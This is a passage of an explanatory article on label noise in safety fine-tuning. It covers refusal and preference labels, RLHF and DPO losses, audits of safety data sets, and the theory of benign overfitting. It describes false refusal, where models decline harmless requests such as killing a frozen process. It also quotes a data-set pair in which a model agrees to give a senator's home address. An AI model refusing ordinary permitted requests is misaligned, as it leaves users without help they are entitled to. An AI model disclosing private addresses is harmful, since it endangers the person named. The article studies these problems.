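# Does fitting noisy human safety labels exactly harm or help a fine-tuned model?

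## What it means to fit noisy safety labels exactly

In safety fine-tuning, developers use labelled examples to teach a language model, already trained on a large body of text, which requests to decline and which answers to prefer. People supply many of the labels and other models supply the rest. Some labels are wrong because someone misread a request or understood the policy differently from the person who wrote it. A large model can fit the labels exactly, reproducing even the wrong ones. Statisticians have long asked whether an exact fit does harm beyond what the wrong labels do anyway, and their usual answer has changed in the last ten years.

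### Two kinds of safety label

A refusal label is a training target that specifies whether the model should decline or answer a given request. For example, the correct label for "How do I kill a process that has frozen my laptop?" is to answer, but a hurried labeller might see the word "kill" and mark the request for refusal. The training set then pairs a harmless question with a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the target text, word by word, given the request. With enough mistaken labels like this one, the model may start to decline harmless requests in general, a fault known as false refusal.

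XSTest, a common test for this fault, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. A refusal label records whether a model declined, not the quality of its answer, and a model can answer an unsafe prompt without saying anything harmful. When *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used XSTest on a model without safety training, an automatic grader judged only 62% of the model's non-refusing answers to unsafe prompts to be harmful.

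A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks one as better or safer. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. One response names bleach and ammonia and explains that the fumes are toxic. The other refuses to answer. A developer who regards the first response as safety advice wants it labelled as better, but a labeller who considers refusal the safe choice picks the second. Because there are only two options, a wrong preference label is always the reverse of the right one, so researchers call such labels "flipped".

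### How preference labels reach the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way of training on preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked outputs from the models. The researchers used those rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Any wrong preference labels are used to train the reward model, and the language model then learns from that model's scores.

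The usual link between scores and labels is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

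The probability that the model gives a label depends only on the margin, which is the score of the response labeled better minus the score of the other. A margin of 0 gives the label a probability of 50%, a margin of 2 about 88%, and a margin of −2 about 12%. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, averaged over the pairs. This loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

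Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can do the scoring. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy from before the training, $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The score of a response $y$ is a measure of how much likelier the training has made it:

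$$s(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The loss on one pair is then $-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$. The difference between the two scores is again a margin. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. This loss has the same form as the reward model's, so a wrong label affects both models in much the same way.

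Each pair's gradient has a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so a pair with a margin of −3 gets about twenty times the weight of a pair with a margin of 3. At the start of DPO, all pairs have equal weight because the model and its frozen copy are identical, which makes every margin 0. As the model learns the general pattern, correctly labelled pairs gain positive margins and lose weight. A mislabelled pair that the model now ranks correctly has a negative margin and gains weight, so mislabelled pairs make up a growing share of the total weight as training continues. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, point to this weighting as a reason to expect the ordinary losses to overfit bad labels.

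### Label noise, interpolation and clean test error

Label noise means training labels that differ from the label the developer's standard would give, so experiments have to choose a standard. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a large "gold" reward model and counted as noisy any preference that disagreed with it. In a real safety project, the standard is a written policy that people can read in more than one way, and which labels count as noise depends on which reading is chosen as the right one. The choice can also change how the trained model behaves. For example, *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) trained models on 465 preference pairs under two labelling schemes. Refusal of benign prompts averaged 40.5% under one scheme and 45.6% under the other, while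 refusal of toxic prompts stayed at about 85% under both.

The flip rate, usually written $\eta$, is the share of binary labels that are reversed. In the standard model, which Wang and colleagues use, the labeller reports the true preference with probability $1-\eta$ and the opposite with probability $\eta$. Most published estimates for preference data range from 20% to 40%.

Interpolation means that the model reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. With refusal labels, the model declines or answers each training request as labeled. With preference pairs, every margin is positive. The loss doesn't have to be close to zero, because a margin slightly above 0 already puts the two responses in the labeled order.

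A model can fit every label exactly only if the labels don't contradict each other. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on a single pair that they labelled repeatedly, with 20% or 40% of the labels reversed. The model's probability for the better response settled near $1-\eta$, the share of correct labels (80% or 60%), so the better response still ranked first. When a pair has only one label, no other label on that pair can offset a mistake, and a model with spare capacity can memorize it. Exact fitting is therefore mainly a concern for data sets with many different examples and few labels on each.

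Clean test error is error on new cases, measured against correct labels. It can differ greatly from error measured against labels as noisy as the training set. If a model's clean error is $e$ and a random share $\eta$ of the test labels are flipped, the measured error is $\eta + e(1-2\eta)$. With a fifth of the labels flipped, a perfect model appears to be wrong 20% of the time, and a model with 5% clean error appears to be wrong 23% of the time. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, but the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so much of the apparent error may be disagreement among people.

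### Why a perfect fit once looked like a mistake

Classical statisticians distrusted interpolation because a curve that passes through every noisy data point has fit the noise, and so should predict poorly between the points. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes a standard textbook, which says interpolating fits are "unlikely to predict future data well at all." The theory behind this view limits the gap between training error and error on new data by limiting how flexible the class of possible models is, so it gives no guarantee for a class that can fit anything.

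Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) challenged this view in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, replaced the training labels with random ones that had no relation to the images, and trained ordinary image networks with unchanged settings. An Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels, but only 9.8% on the test set, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, and 89% on the test set. Turning off the usual methods for preventing memorization lowered that test accuracy only to about 86%. On ImageNet, with a million images in 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95% of the random labels.

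So a network flexible enough to memorize nonsense can also learn something real, and we cannot tell which it has done from its flexibility alone. The researchers also varied the share of corrupted labels from none to all. The networks fitted the training set perfectly in every case, but test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At moderate levels of corruption, the networks had memorized the wrong labels and still predicted much better than chance on the test set.

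None of this refuted the older theorems. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that lacking a guarantee does not prove that a model will fail. They also explain why the older kind of guarantee cannot help once labels are noisy. If even the best possible model errs on a share $q$ of new noisy cases, an interpolating model errs on at least that share too. Its training error is zero, so the gap between the two errors is at least $q$ however much data there is.

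The common explanation is that many models fit the data perfectly and training tends to select a simple one. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that the effect is not unique to neural networks, since a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well. Wilson adds that long-standing bounds based on how far a trained model can be compressed already account for the effect. Sterkenburg and colleagues find these explanations less satisfying because they know of no theorem that links an individual model's simplicity to good prediction.

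Their doubt is partly justified for noisy labels, because random flips can't be compressed. If a fifth of binary labels are flipped at random, describing a model that stores them all takes at least about 0.72 bits per label. Wilson's compression bound on the error is then roughly 0.5, the same as guessing by coin toss. The model's actual error may be far lower, but this bound can't show that.

The experiments also loosened the meaning of a word. "Overfitting" used to mean both a suspiciously close fit and the poor predictions that were supposed to follow. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) keeps only the literal sense, the close fit, and treats the quality of the predictions as a separate matter. Three terms now describe what can follow as the training set grows:

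- Benign overfitting is interpolating noisy data while test error still approaches the best achievable.
- Tempered overfitting is interpolating noisy data and settling at a test error above the best achievable, but bounded.
- Catastrophic overfitting is interpolating noisy data and ending with unbounded error, or with predictions no better than chance.

### What noise costs and what fitting it costs

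The effect of noisy labels is easy to confuse with the effect of fitting them exactly. The effect of noise is the difference in clean test error between a model trained on noisy labels and one trained on clean labels. The effect of exact fitting, or interpolation, is the change in the noisy-label model's clean test error from just before it starts to fit the wrong labels to after it has fitted them all. Suppose a model trained on clean labels errs on 4% of new cases, and a model trained on noisy labels errs on 7% before fitting the wrong labels and 12% afterwards. The noise has added 8 percentage points of error, 5 of which came from the exact fit. If the error had stayed at 7%, exact fitting would have added nothing, but the noise would still have added 3 points.

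Many experiments on language models make only the first comparison. Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a model with 770 million parameters at noise rates from 5% to 50%, and measured its win rate, which is how often its answers beat those of the model they started from. Ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Wang and colleagues flipped extra labels in a dialogue data set, and the win rate of a DPO-trained model with 3 billion parameters fell from 85.4% with no added flips to 80.4% at a 20% flip rate and 69.8% at 40%. Both studies clearly show that noise hurts, but neither reports what share of the wrong labels the model fitted.

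Win rates alone cannot establish that DPO overfits noisy preferences. Wang and colleagues take ordinary DPO's lower win rates, compared with their corrected loss, as confirmation that it does. They may well be right, but a model that memorized no individual pair would also learn more slowly and less reliably from noisy data. At a flip rate of 40%, 60 of every 100 pairs push the model the right way and 40 push it the wrong way, a net push of 20. The partial-corruption experiment by Zhang and colleagues has a similar gap, since it trained every network until it fitted all the training data and doesn't show how the same networks performed earlier in training.

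In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) found that fitting noisy labels exactly led to higher test error than stopping early on small image tasks. They trained networks to tell photographed zeros from ones with part of the training labels flipped. As the training set grew, networks stopped early came close to zero clean test error, even at sizable flip rates. Networks trained to fit every label exactly settled at an error that rose roughly in line with the flip rate. In a further experiment, they tracked one network as it trained on noisy numerical targets. Its test error came close to the best achievable early on, then rose from about the point where training error fell below the noise level.

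Stopping training early gives a model less time to learn wrong labels, but also less time to learn rare or difficult cases with correct labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fitting wrong labels. Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised models for 16 passes over the data. One standard measure of fit on held-out text got worse after the first pass, but human ratings of the answers kept improving. Extra training can help and harm a model at the same time, so the number of passes is a poor measure of how many wrong labels it has learned.

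A study is therefore evidence about the harm of interpolation only if it reports how well the model fitted the wrong labels. Overall training accuracy often doesn't show this. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, a model that learns every correct label and none of the wrong ones scores 80%, and a model that fits them all scores 100%. A model that scores 90% could have fitted half of the wrong labels, or all of them while missing some correct ones. Accuracy on just the flipped examples shows how many wrong labels the model fitted, and researchers who flipped the labels themselves can measure it because they know which examples those are.

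## How noisy safety labels are, and what kind of noise they contain

Nobody knows which labels in a real safety data set are wrong, so auditors estimate how many are. They relabel a sample, give the same examples to several labellers, or check whether one person gives the same answer twice. Their estimates range from under 1% to more than 80%, mostly because different auditors count different things as errors.

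Where the errors fall also matters. Random flips are equally likely on every example, so the correct label usually stays in the majority across many similar prompts. Content-dependent errors collect on particular topics or kinds of answer, where wrong labels can outnumber correct ones. A model can then learn the error as a general rule without memorizing any single example. Many theorems on interpolation assume random flips.

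### What audits have found

Several audits cover HH-RLHF, a collection of preference pairs that Anthropic published in 2022 and that developers have used to train more than 200 models. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), the collection combines two data sets. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked a model for advice and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of the two.

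Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched the 160,800 training pairs for labels that clash with those on similar prompts. For each pair, they measured how much a language model's confidence in the recorded label changed after it saw a similar pair with its label. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each of the 8,500 pairs with the most unusual changes to the similar pair that contradicted it most. Gemini faulted 32.4% of these pairs, compared with 14.9% of 1,490 pairs chosen at random. In the test set, it faulted 18.4% of random pairs.

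The figures for random pairs are the better estimates of overall noise, but they depend heavily on the judge. Song and colleagues also had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the test pairs they had audited with Gemini, and all three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of them. Only 38 of the 191 errors Gemini had reported in the test set were confirmed by both other models. The models differed mainly in how bad a label had to be before they marked it as wrong.

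Other researchers measure how often labellers disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had five language models relabel answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances from BeaverTails, a set of questions and model answers labelled safe or unsafe. Any two models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the samples. When two labellers differ on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong by whatever standard the developer chooses. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 10–20%, and average at least 5–10%. They could be higher, since two models can make the same mistake. The researchers expect people to disagree more than models do. Extrapolating from one category of harm, they estimate that a new team of human labellers might change 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels.

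Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether individual labellers are consistent. One of their data sets, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and counted people as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme, compared with random selections of their own ratings. On average, the more consistent half rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. The abstract presents this figure as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent annotators, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

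Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated majority verdicts by panels of five people, counting a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 prompts flip when only the consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the inconsistent half does. With panels this small, some verdicts would probably flip after any change of annotators. The measure of inconsistency is imperfect too, because a careful person who rates serious privacy questions differently from mild ones will seem inconsistent within that theme. The simulation is therefore better evidence that verdicts depend on who is on the panel than that the consistent half is right.

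Oesterling and colleagues trace disagreement to mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous policies and differences in values. Audits of preference data suggest a fourth source, labels that correctly record something other than safety.

### Slips

A slip is a label that the labeller would correct after rereading the example or the instructions. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) give an example from JailJudge, a safety data set. They used a system of debating language models to check the data set against written policies. In the example, a user asks how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, and the model lists the steps and presents the mixture as a way to regulate blood sugar. The data set's label is "safe", although under one of the policies a model must not present false information as fact, especially where it could harm the public.

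Misclicks are the closest thing in safety data to random flips, because a labeller is about as likely to press the wrong button on one example as on another. The diabetes label was probably an error of judgment. The request contains no alarming words and the answer sounds confident, so a labeller without medical knowledge could easily miss the danger. Errors like this occur mostly on harmful answers that look harmless.

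A labeller who misunderstands the task can make the same mistake hundreds of times. Oesterling and colleagues found this in DICES, a set of 350 conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. The instructions were to judge only the model's response, but some people marked conversations as unsafe whenever the user was being harmful, even if the model responded well. The researchers identified this pattern by fitting a short list of if-then rules to each person's labels and comparing it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

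These slips are highly content-dependent. They occur only when a model has responded safely to a harmful user, so ordinary questions, such as those about cooking, are unaffected. If enough labellers made them, a model trained on the labels would learn that good refusals are unsafe. More labels from the same people wouldn't help, but clearer instructions probably would.

### Ambiguous policies

Some labellers who understand the task and read carefully still disagree, because the policy can be interpreted in more than one way. In some DICES conversations, the model changes the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts called this safe, but some raters called it unsafe because the model had not challenged a harmful statement. Raters also disagreed about cases where the model asks a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which avoids giving harmful information but invites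 the user to continue. Oesterling and colleagues consider the policy unclear on both points.

Anthropic deliberately gave crowdworkers no definition of harm for the harmless part of HH-RLHF, to get more varied conversations. Chehbouni and colleagues found that some workers tried to provoke the model with questions about violent crime, while others asked what it would write in alphabet soup.

Noise from an ambiguous policy is partly random. Suppose that 30% of labellers think changing the subject is unsafe, and that each example goes to one labeller picked at random. About 30% of the examples in which the model changes the subject will then be labelled "unsafe", and which ones will be random. Hardly any plain refusals will get that label. The flip rate is close to zero on clear cases and can approach 50% on borderline ones, so an average over the whole data set is accurate for neither. If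 a single labeller or a single model labels everything, the randomness disappears, and the same reading of the policy is applied to every borderline case, whether or not that reading is correct.

Ambiguity is also hard to detect from the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so having the same person label an item twice won't reveal the difference.

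### Disagreement over values

Clearer wording doesn't settle every dispute. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models had given to invented mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences. They then rated the answers on eight qualities, including potential harm, correctness and empathy, using a detailed five-point scale for each.

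Their agreement was still poor. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, below a common minimum of 0.40. This measure is also low when the answers are similar, so it may exaggerate the disagreement. The raters disagreed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least on answers about ADHD, but the gap was only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

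The raters disagreed systematically. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for how clearly they conveyed the model's limits. Of the 170 answers that a colleague scored 4, this psychiatrist scored 163 a 2. Interviews showed that the strict rater gave high marks only if the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if it didn't pose as a therapist and suggested professional help. Both positions are reasonable, and an average score of 3 would represent neither.

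With only three raters, the study can't show how common such splits are among psychiatrists, but it does show that expertise and training don't always remove them. Larger groups of ordinary raters also disagree. In DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found that Millennial raters objected when a model answered a flat-Earth claim with friendly talk about nature, while older raters were more likely to accept the response. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), culture affects labels even in general safety data sets not designed to bring out cultural differences. Earlier studies cited there found that raters' moral values and individual habits predict their labels better than broad demographic categories do.

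Differences in values are hard to separate from ambiguity because, as Oesterling and colleagues note, clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. For example, a developer could end the psychiatrists' dispute over the labels by requiring every answer to remind the user that they are talking to an AI, but this would mean taking one side. Labels from the other side would then count as noise, however well considered they are. Those labels depend on the topic of the prompt and the outlook of the labeller, so they behave like random flips only if labellers with different outlooks are assigned to prompts at random.

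### Labels that record something else

The largest figures come from preference data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) looked for pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify every response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set from Peking University, and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. Only 11.8% of all the pairs met both conditions.

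These percentages are not flip rates. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the chosen response is the safer of the two, and both can be unsafe. If one response gives full instructions for making a weapon and the other gives half of them, a labeller who picks the second has followed the instructions correctly. A true flip, in a data set meant to teach safety, is a pair with an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected one. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many there were, but their totals imply it:

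| Verdict of GPT-4o-mini | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe (flipped) | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Fewer than one in 200 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs has an inverted label, according to Kumar and colleagues' own judge, so their description of the labels as "effectively inverted" overstates the problem. In most of the other pairs, the label correctly ranks two bad answers, or at least doesn't rank a bad answer above a good one.

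The HH-RLHF figure has a different explanation. The harmless part contains only about 42,000 conversations, so a sample of 49,388 pairs must include many from the helpful part. Labels in the helpful part record which answer was more helpful, often on subjects such as cooking or history where both answers are safe. They are wrong only if a developer treats them as safety labels. In one pair that Kumar and colleagues print, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. Training on that pair as a safety example would push the model toward complying with such requests.

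Chehbouni and colleagues sorted about 4,200 chosen responses from the harmless part by hand. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model gave no useful answer, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

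That 43.7% is far above the 6.6% of chosen HH-RLHF responses that GPT-4o-mini labelled unsafe, largely because the 6.6% also covers the helpful pairs. The harmless part is about 27% of the data, so if every harmful choice came from it, 43.7% of that part would be around 12% of the whole. GPT-4o-mini's leniency may explain some of the remaining gap. Kumar and colleagues compared its labels with human verdicts on 200 model answers. The two agreed on 93%, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements GPT-4o-mini had labelled an unsafe answer safe. Those answers came from safety benchmarks, though, so its error rate on the preference data could be different.

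Label noise is least like random flips when the labels record something other than whether a response is safe, such as which of two responses is safer. Everyone who follows the instructions would give the same label, so collecting more labels or taking a majority vote doesn't help, and measuring agreement between labellers wouldn't reveal the problem. The errors also depend entirely on the content of the responses, because the safer of two responses is still unsafe when both are unsafe.

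### Is disagreement noise?

Many researchers object to treating disagreement as error. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed, describes this view, known as perspectivism. Its supporters hold that labellers disagree because people differ, tasks are ambiguous and context matters. They want developers to keep the disagreement in the data and model it. If a third of qualified people consider an answer harmful, that share is useful to a developer, but it is lost when only the majority label is kept.

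Oesterling and colleagues looked at what majority voting removes from DICES. They fitted rules to the majority's labels and to those of each demographic group, then looked for answers that a group considered unsafe and the majority considered safe. Most groups had rules that picked out some of these answers. A model trained only on the majority labels would not learn that anyone objected. The psychiatrists' ratings support perspectivism more directly, because each psychiatrist could explain the standard behind their scores.

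Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some labels express no stable preference. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse's work in 1964, which found that many people give nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Safety labellers can do the same. In PRISM, a data set of ratings of chatbot responses, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

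The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real preference, and that in 14 the person had formed one on the spot, based on what seemed important at that moment. Four looked like mistakes in doing the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of 281 paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, although the two prompts meant the same thing.

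These cases show that unstable labels exist, but not how common they are in training data. The 44 PRISM cases included only ones where the scores differed, and the PluriHarms comparison used only three pairs of equivalent prompts, chosen by one researcher. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many labels are stable, especially when one response is clearly better. Inattention is a simpler explanation for some of the changes, although they report inconsistency even among people who passed attention checks.

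Perspectivists are mostly concerned with disagreement between people, while Ghafouri and colleagues are mostly concerned with differences between one person's answers. Asking the same people again can help distinguish the two. If each person repeats their original answer, the disagreement between them reflects something lasting, whether a value or a private reading of the policy. If their answers change, keeping every label as a separate perspective also preserves a good deal of random variation. Neither side's evidence supports treating all the noise as random flips. In PluriHarms, for example, less consistent labellers tended to rate the prompts as less harmful.

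The dispute matters when a model interpolates its labels, meaning that it fits every one exactly. Suppose 70% of qualified labellers would call a certain kind of answer safe, and each training example has one label. A model that learns the general pattern can give such answers a 70% probability of being safe, which preserves the disagreement. A model that fits every label exactly has to call some of them safe and others unsafe, depending on who labelled each one. For a perspectivist, the exact fit loses valuable information about how people disagree. If the labels were unstable, the model has memorized judgments that the same people might not repeat.

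## Theorems in which fitting wrong labels does no harm

A model that has memorized a wrong label will give a wrong answer if it is given the same request again. How much harm this does depends on how the memorized label affects the model's answers to other requests. Since 2019, mathematicians have proved that this effect can be close to zero for several simple kinds of model, even when the model fits every wrong label in its training set.

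The proofs all rely on the model having many features that hardly affect its predictions. The model can use those features to fit the noise and leave the useful ones almost unchanged. This is easiest to see in linear regression, where the theory is also most complete.

### Linear regression with spare features

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a harm rating, by multiplying each feature of an input by a coefficient and adding up the results. If $x_i$ holds the features of training example $i$, its label is

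$$y_i = x_i^\top \theta^* + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the ideal coefficients and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce every label exactly, noise included. Bartlett and colleagues studied the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm interpolator:

$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

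Here $X$ is the table of training features, with one row per example, and $y$ is the list of labels. Gradient descent reaches the same solution if all the coefficients start at zero.

The theorem concerns excess risk, which is the expected squared error of $\hat\theta$ on a new case minus that of $\theta^*$. The noise in the new label adds the same amount to both errors and cancels, so excess risk is the expected squared error against correct labels, or clean test error.

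Excess risk depends on how the features vary. After a suitable rotation, the features become uncorrelated directions with variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$. A direction with a large variance differs a lot between inputs, so a mistake in its coefficient affects most predictions. A mistake in the coefficient of a low-variance direction has little effect. Bartlett and colleagues set aside the $k$ strongest directions and describe the rest, whose variances add up to $S_k = \lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots$, with two "effective ranks":

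$$r_k = \frac{S_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{S_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots}.$$

Both ranks count the remaining directions, but the count is lower when their variances are uneven. With 500 remaining directions, both ranks are 500 if the variances are equal and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance.

The split point $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant greater than 1 that the proof doesn't compute. In other words, $k^*$ is the number of strong directions we have to set aside before the rest are numerous and even enough to outnumber the examples. If $k^*$ is a small fraction of $n$, the label noise adds an error of order

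$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The upper and lower bounds have this form and differ only by constant factors. If $k^*$ is too large, or no $k$ satisfies the condition, the error is at least a fixed fraction of $\sigma^2$.

The two terms correspond closely to the two sources of error this reference distinguishes. Estimating $k^*$ coefficients from $n$ noisy labels adds an error of about $\sigma^2 k^*/n$ whether or not the model fits the labels exactly, so this error comes from the noise. The term $n/R_{k^*}$ reflects the error added by storing the noise in the weak directions, which is due to the exact fit.

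### An example with 1,000 examples

Take 1,000 training examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1, and $d$ weak directions with variance 0.0001. The formula gives very different results for 100,000 weak directions and for 2,000:

| | $d$ = 100,000 | $d$ = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance of the weak directions | 10 | 0.2 |
| $r_{10}$ and $R_{10}$ | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost of estimating the strong directions, $k^*/n$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
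| Cost of storing the noise, $n/R_{k^*}$ | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Error from label noise | about 0.02σ² | about 0.51σ² |

These figures omit the theorem's constants. With 2,000 weak directions, $r_{10}$ is only twice the number of examples, so $k^*$ is 10 only if $b$ is at most 2. If $b$ is larger, there is no split point and the theorem gives only its constant lower bound. For Gaussian features, a direct calculation shows that fitting the noise adds an error of about 0.01σ² with 100,000 weak directions and about σ² with 2,000. The formula is therefore accurate with 100,000 directions but gives only about half the correct value with 2,000.

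The noise does little harm with 100,000 weak directions because each example has its own pattern of values across them, and the patterns barely overlap. The squared length of a pattern is about 10, while the inner product of two different patterns is typically about 0.03. To fit an error $\varepsilon_i$ in one label, the model adds $\varepsilon_i/10$ times that example's pattern to its coefficients. This moves its prediction on that example by $\varepsilon_i$ but its prediction on a new example by only about $0.003\,\varepsilon_i$. The shifts from all 1,000 training labels have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is about $0.1\sigma$. Squaring that gives the $0.01\sigma^2$ in the table.

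With 2,000 weak directions, the patterns overlap much more. The model still fits every label, but each label error now moves the prediction on a new example by about 2% of the error's size, and the 1,000 shifts add up to at least $0.7\sigma$.

Too many weak directions can also do harm, because the minimum-norm solution spreads the true signal across them as well as the noise. With 100,000 weak directions, the strong coefficients come out about 1% too small. With 100 million, they would be about 91% too small, so the model would have learned little even though the label noise would do almost no harm. The theorem has a separate term for this loss, which is small only if the total variance divided by the largest single variance is small compared with $n$. That ratio is 20 in the example with 100,000 weak directions, which has 1,000 training examples.

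It is hard to judge from the theorem how often real data would meet these conditions. In an infinite-dimensional space with fixed variances, the conditions are very narrow. Bartlett and colleagues showed that among variances that fall off as $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only if $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ is greater than 1. The conditions are much easier to meet when the dimension is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Data then meet them if a few directions have high variance and all the others have the same small variance, as in the example.

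The theorem also assumes that the noise averages to zero for every input, which is true of random mistakes but not of a shared misreading of the instructions. If labellers consistently mark good refusals as unsafe, as some DICES raters did, the average label for those refusals is wrong. Under the theorem, that average counts as signal, so a model that learned it perfectly would have zero excess risk by the theorem's measure.

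A low average error can also hide large changes on individual inputs. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) points out that replacing one training example can noticeably change an interpolating model, although mostly in directions that contribute little to average error. A new request that nearly copies a mislabelled one would resemble it in those directions too, so the model would probably repeat the mistake.

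### Classifiers only need the right sign

A refusal label has two possible values, so a model trained on such labels needs only the correct sign, not the correct number. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, studied inputs of the form

$$x = y\mu + z,$$

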